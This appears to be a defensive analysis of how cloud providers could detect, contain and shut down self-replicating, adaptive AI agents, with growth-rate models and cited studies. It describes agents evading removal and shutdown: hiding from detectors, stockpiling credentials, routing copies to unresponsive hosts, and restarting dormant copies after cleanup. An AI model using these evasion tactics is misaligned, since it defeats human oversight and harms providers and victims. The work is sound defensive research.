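
An adaptive agent changes its methods after observing what failed. Ordinary malware mostly does what its author programmed, so if a defence stops it, the author has to notice and write something new. An adaptive agent could do some of that itself, perhaps within minutes.

Agents have already adapted to obstacles in small ways. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), an agent first tried to replace the copies that an outside process kept removing, then changed its strategy when that didn't work. During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents passed commands and data through several public services. Matsuoka (2026) notes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that when one of these channels failed, the agents switched to another.

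Adaptation is also unreliable. The small models that Guan and colleagues used for their worm tended to repeat failed attacks, so the researchers added a step that checked each new plan against past attempts. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that rewrites its own instructions or tools can break things that used to work. An agent can adapt only to what it observes, so when a copy disappears, the others may not know whether a provider detected it, a payment failed or the machine broke down.

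### Hiding from detection slows the agent down

Detectors that look for fixed patterns would fare worst. The worm that Guan and colleagues built left consistent traces, such as connections on unusual network ports and the use of the same stolen passwords on several machines. But they chose not to make it hide, and they expect that a future worm could use its reasoning to avoid such traces. A rule that a provider writes from one captured copy may therefore not match the next.

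Other signals are harder to avoid. Every order for a machine still passes through the control plane, and a replicator that carries its model has to move many gigabytes to each new group of hosts. The agent could order fewer machines or wait longer between copies to avoid detection, but then it would spread more slowly, so a detector can help even when it catches nothing.

Providers can also limit what the agent learns. An agent with its own account could read the evidence in an abuse notice and stop doing whatever drew the complaint. Honest customers need that evidence to fix their machines, so providers shouldn't simply withhold it. When the evidence is strong, they could isolate the suspected machines first and send the details afterwards.

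Copies of the agent have to communicate to share what they have learned, which gives investigators a way to connect their accounts. If they never communicate, their accounts are harder to connect, but each copy has to learn from its own mistakes.

An agent can most easily look ordinary in an account it opened itself, because the provider has no earlier activity to compare against. In a stolen account, the provider can compare the agent's activity with the owner's past use, and the owner may question even a small extra charge. An agent with a willing customer might not need to hide, because the customer can tell the provider that the unusual activity is intentional. The provider then has to decide whether to accept that explanation.

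### A refused credential stays refused

Even a clever agent can't use a revoked credential, but it can collect others beforehand. Copies of the worm in the Guan test shared the passwords they found, so one copy could use a password another had just stolen from a different machine. Defenders would have to block all the collected credentials at nearly the same time, as with the 19 identities in the Sysdig case.

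Revocation is much stronger against an API-dependent replicator, because the hosted model does the agent's reasoning. Once the model company cuts off access, the copy can only follow steps it prepared earlier, such as a script that tries a second key.

According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which proposes a way to trace agents to their owners, even malicious operators use hosted models because they are convenient and the most capable. The paper cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets. The company hosting the model logs each call against an account. An agent could avoid this logging by running a model on its own machines, but it would need suitable chips and would usually have to use a weaker model, which would probably make it worse at adapting.

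Revoking credentials works best in a stolen account, where the owner wants the intruder out and can help identify which credentials are legitimate. If the workload opened the account itself, it has the root user's password and can replace any lesser credentials the provider revokes, so the provider has to suspend the account. The provider also has to act against the account if the customer is willingly hosting the workload, because the customer can issue a new credential within minutes.

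### A stopped copy can't adapt, but the others can

A program on a stopped machine can't respond to anything. Barnett and colleagues think that shutting down AI systems confined to data centres is technically fairly straightforward. The problem is copies that defenders haven't found, which might stay idle until the search ends.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containment, which keeps an AI system from operating freely, from neutralization, which eliminates the threat. If defenders relax containment before neutralizing the system, dormant copies can restart under the same conditions as before. He is writing about catastrophes, but a small business could have the same problem. Guan and colleagues point out that surviving copies can break into a cleaned machine again, so the owner needs to close the original security hole before reconnecting the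 machine.

Gruetzemacher also recommends different responses to accidents and adversaries. For accidents, he prefers circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that people can quickly reset, because the trouble stops once the connection is broken. For an adversary that works against each response, he recommends a planned series of stronger measures, which defenders keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

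A provider often won't know at first whether it is dealing with a runaway script or an adaptive agent. The provider could begin by freezing orders for new machines, which does little harm if the alarm is false. The owner of a runaway script would probably contact support. If the workload instead tried to get machines through another account, the provider would have good reason to isolate everything connected to it.

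If the agent opened the account itself, the provider can keep the account closed, so the agent's only protection is having copies elsewhere. If the account was stolen, the owner needs the machines back, and any machine or backup that is restored may contain a hidden copy that starts running again. A customer who runs the agent willingly could be the hardest to deal with, because they can restart it from a saved copy at another provider and help it when it gets stuck.

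### Identity checks depend on how many providers use them

If a provider checks new customers against government passport records, an agent can't sign up with an invented identity. It would have to find another way in, such as a provider with looser checks, a stolen account or a person willing to sign up on its behalf. Claude Mythos 5 did something similar when an email service required a phone number and it found another service that didn't. Whether an agent gets in this way depends partly on its skill and partly on how many providers run the check.

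*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a proposed registration system for AI agents. An agent would have to present a credential whenever it dealt with a participating business for computing, payment or data. Each business that joined would be one more that unregistered agents couldn't use, though the credential wouldn't stop an agent from hacking a device. The system would cover more agents if registration began before they were in widespread use.

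Identity checks matter most when a workload opens its own account, and hardly matter when it steals one. A customer who willingly hosts the workload can pass the check under their own name. The check doesn't stop the workload in that case, but it gives the provider a real person to question and to refuse next time.

### How quickly must copies disappear?

No measure has to work every time, as long as providers remove copies faster than the remaining copies replace them.

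Suppose each copy starts *g* new copies a day on average, and defenders remove copies at a rate of *r* per copy per day. The number of copies, *N*, then changes by (*g* − *r*) × *N* a day, so it falls only if *r* is greater than *g*.

If the number of copies would double every three days without removals, *g* is ln(2)/3, or about 0.23 a day. At a constant removal rate *r*, copies last 1/*r* days on average, so their number falls only if that average is less than 1/0.23, or about 4.3 days.

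Three days is only an example. For any doubling time, copies have to last less than about 1.44 times that long on average. Palisade Research's agents took about 54 minutes to make each copy in a test where nobody resisted. If every copy could sustain that pace, defenders would have to remove copies within about 78 minutes on average.

An adaptive agent could raise *g* by finding new ways to spread, and could lower *r* by avoiding whatever got earlier copies removed.

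### When one copy in ten lands where nobody acts

Providers don't all respond equally fast. Suppose 90% of new copies land with providers that remove them after one day on average, and the other 10% land with hosts where nobody acts. Let *A* be the number of copies at the responsive providers and *B* the number at the other hosts. Copies in both places start new ones at the same rate, so:

- Change in *A* per day = 0.9*g*(*A* + *B*) − *A*
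- Change in *B* per day = 0.1*g*(*A* + *B*)

After a while, *A* and *B* settle into a fixed ratio and grow at the same daily rate, *x*. The change in *A* is then *xA*, and the change in *B* is *xB*. Rearranging the two equations gives:

- *A* = 0.9*g*(*A* + *B*) / (*x* + 1)
- *B* = 0.1*g*(*A* + *B*) / *x*

Adding these together and dividing by (*A* + *B*) gives:

1 = 0.9*g* / (*x* + 1) + 0.1*g* / *x*

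Multiplying through by *x*(*x* + 1) turns this into a quadratic equation:

*x*² + (1 − *g*)*x* − 0.1*g* = 0

With *g* at 0.231, the positive solution is about 0.029, so the workload still grows by about 2.9% a day and doubles in about 24 days instead of three. By then, about 80% of its copies are at the hosts where nobody acts, although only 10% of new copies land there.

The same method gives results for other assumptions:

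| Assumption | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| Nobody removes any copies | Doubles in 3 days |
| 90% land with providers that remove them in a day, 10% where nobody acts | Doubles in about 24 days |
| As above, but the responsive providers take one hour | Doubles in about 30 days |
| As in the 24-day case, but only 1% land where nobody acts | Doubles in about 230 days |
| As in the 24-day case, but half land where nobody acts | Doubles in about 5 days |
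| As in the 24-day case, but the slow hosts remove copies after two weeks | Halves in about 17 days |

Once the responsive providers act within a day, making them faster hardly helps, and getting the slow hosts to act is much more useful. In this example, the number of copies would start to fall if the slow hosts removed each copy within about 34 days on average.

The calculation assumes unlimited hosts, constant rates and fixed placement. In reality, careless hosts would run out of machines, especially machines with AI chips, and growth there would slow. But an adaptive agent wouldn't keep sending 90% of its copies to providers that quickly delete them. If it learned to send half of them to careless hosts instead, the number of copies would double in about five days, at least until those hosts filled up.

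The equations also assume that defenders remove copies separately. But a model company could stop every API-dependent copy at once by revoking a shared key, and a provider could close many accounts together if it found that they shared a payment card.

### Copies that help one another

A group of agents might be better than a single agent at breaking into new machines. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, show that this can create a critical size below which a group loses copies faster than it adds them. A group above that size grows, even though no individual agent has become more capable.

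In one of their examples, to replace its losses, a group of agents needs at least a 20% chance of success per attempt. A group of 16 has only a 10% chance, so it shrinks. The chance rises slowly as agents join, so a group would need more than about 463 agents to grow. By their formula, raising the loss rate by half would raise that threshold to about 21,000.

Crawley and Tanaka chose these values for illustration and don't say that any existing group is near such a threshold. They also assume that computing never becomes scarce and that larger groups are no easier to detect. But if cooperation works this way, removing many copies at once could be more effective than removing the same number over several months, because the survivors might be too few to recover.

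### Slow reasoning gives defenders time

An agent that has to work out how to break into each machine spreads slowly. The worm in the Guan test took about five days to reach half of its small network, whereas WannaCry, an ordinary worm, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017. Guan and colleagues say this gives defenders more time to respond, though they expect that time to shrink as models and chips improve.

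The delay applies mainly to new problems. Once an agent works out how to order a machine, it can save the request in a script and repeat it without calling the model. Providers therefore shouldn't expect a workload that rents machines to be as slow as one that breaks into them. Quotas and limits on new accounts would be better ways to slow a workload that rents.

Patching is less effective against an adaptive worm than it was against older worms. WannaCry relied on a flaw for which a patch had existed for months, so installing that patch blocked its main way in. An adaptive worm can look for a different flaw. But each patch still leaves it fewer flaws to exploit, and cleaning a machine without patching it may achieve very little.

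*AgentWorm* (2026) models a worm that spreads among AI assistants through the messages they exchange and can reinfect assistants that have been cleaned. In tests, 63% of the worm's attacks succeeded, according to Matsuoka. If each infected assistant attacked five others per cycle with that success rate, and defenders cleaned half of the infected assistants every cycle, the model's formula implies that about half of all assistants would stay infected. Defenders would have to clean about 76% of infected assistants per cycle to end the outbreak.

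Defenders can also segment a network so that each machine can contact only the machines it needs. Segmentation can limit the spread of an attack even if nobody knows which flaw the agent is using. Guan and colleagues call their unsegmented test network a worst case.

Matsuoka gives a worked example of what isolation can do. One group of agents is well connected and another is more isolated. These are the average numbers of new infections that one infected agent causes before defenders remove it:

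| Infected agent | New infections among connected agents | New infections among isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Connected, before controls | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated, before controls | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Connected, after controls | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Isolated, after controls | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Without the controls, neither group can sustain the outbreak alone, because each infected agent causes less than one new infection within its own group. But the groups reinfect each other, so each generation is about 1.09 times as large as the last. Better isolation and faster removal reduce that ratio to 0.38, and the outbreak dies out.

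The values are invented, but two cloud providers could be in the same position as these groups. Each might see too few new infections within its own cloud to keep the workload going, and wrongly conclude that the outbreak was ending.

Segmentation works best when the agent can't change it. Matsuoka reports that running assistants in temporary sandboxes reduced complete AgentWorm infections to zero in the tests, while the most specific written warnings in the assistants' instructions cut the success rate only from 65% to 37%. But segmenting a victim's network doesn't stop a workload from renting a machine outside it.

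### Defenders can use AI too

Defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face used language models to sort its alerts and to analyse the break-in afterwards. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch flaws in an organisation's own network before an attacker reaches them. Gruetzemacher includes AI countermeasures among the mildest responses to an adversarial system, alongside closer monitoring and targeted isolation.

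Large providers have some clear advantages over an agent that adapts. They can run the strongest available models on their own chips without hiding, and they can study a captured copy in an isolated network to see how it reacts to different measures. A rogue workload has to find computing power for its reasoning while avoiding removal.

But the agent can keep trying after many failures, while a provider can't keep shutting down innocent customers. A defensive AI allowed to suspend accounts on its own could repeat the Railway outage many times in an hour. Having it gather evidence for a person to review would be safer. In the earlier example of a thousand alarms, cutting each check from half an hour to three minutes would reduce the work from 500 hours to 50.

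### Can anyone shut down rogue agents completely?

Some people think rogue agents would survive only on a small scale. In their view, capable agents need large machines and a lot of money, while legitimate AI companies have far more chips and can use them openly. A growing population of agents would also become easier to find, because it would order more computing, make more payments and leave more victims.

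The hardware argument is strong for the largest models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so it would need at least four eight-chip machines even with 80 gigabytes of memory on each chip. An agent that had to rent that much hardware for every copy would have trouble spreading unnoticed.

But agents don't need the largest models to replicate. The worm in the Guan test used a model that fits on one data-centre chip. Palisade Research notes that its two smaller models are within the size range for high-end consumer graphics cards, so agents using them could replicate on cheaper hardware. Agents using these less capable models might do less damage and adapt less well, but they would be able to run on many more machines.

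Larger populations of copies are probably easier to find, but that doesn't mean anyone will remove them. Kimwolf grew to about three million devices while network companies were already blocking its servers. A provider that finds a copy on its own machines can do much more than those companies could, but only if it decides to act.

Others think a complete shutdown may be impossible. Guan and colleagues point out that no AI company could have refused to serve their worm, and that each new infection cost the attacker nothing. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), nobody could enforce a shutdown across all the infrastructure that a loose population of agents might use. Some of the agents' hosts might never answer a complaint.

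The lack of a central switch is a serious problem, but defenders don't necessarily need one. In the growth calculation, the population shrinks if the slow hosts act within about a month, even though nobody controls every host. Matsuoka writes that segmentation, revoking credentials, isolating machines and patching can still interrupt an adaptive worm's spread. Victims whose computing is stolen may also notice a bill or a slow machine.

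Copies without a central server may still share a resource. Qu and colleagues describe agents that draw on a single cryptocurrency wallet, so anyone who controlled the wallet could cut off their funds. An adaptive agent could give each copy its own wallet, but then a copy that ran out of money would have no shared funds to draw on.

Much of the disagreement depends on where the copies are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that switching off a dangerous system works if people can identify the activity in time, reach the machines and stop them without causing greater harm. Those conditions are realistic at a large cloud provider with good evidence, but much less so for personal computers in dozens of countries. Barnett and colleagues say that finding rogue AIs could be effectively impossible, and that it is unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely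 outside data centres.

Even a few surviving copies on slow home computers may be worth chasing. Palisade Research warns that an agent could switch to a different model to run on cheaper hardware, and better open-weight models keep appearing. A copy too weak to get back into a cloud this year might be able to next year, after downloading a better model.
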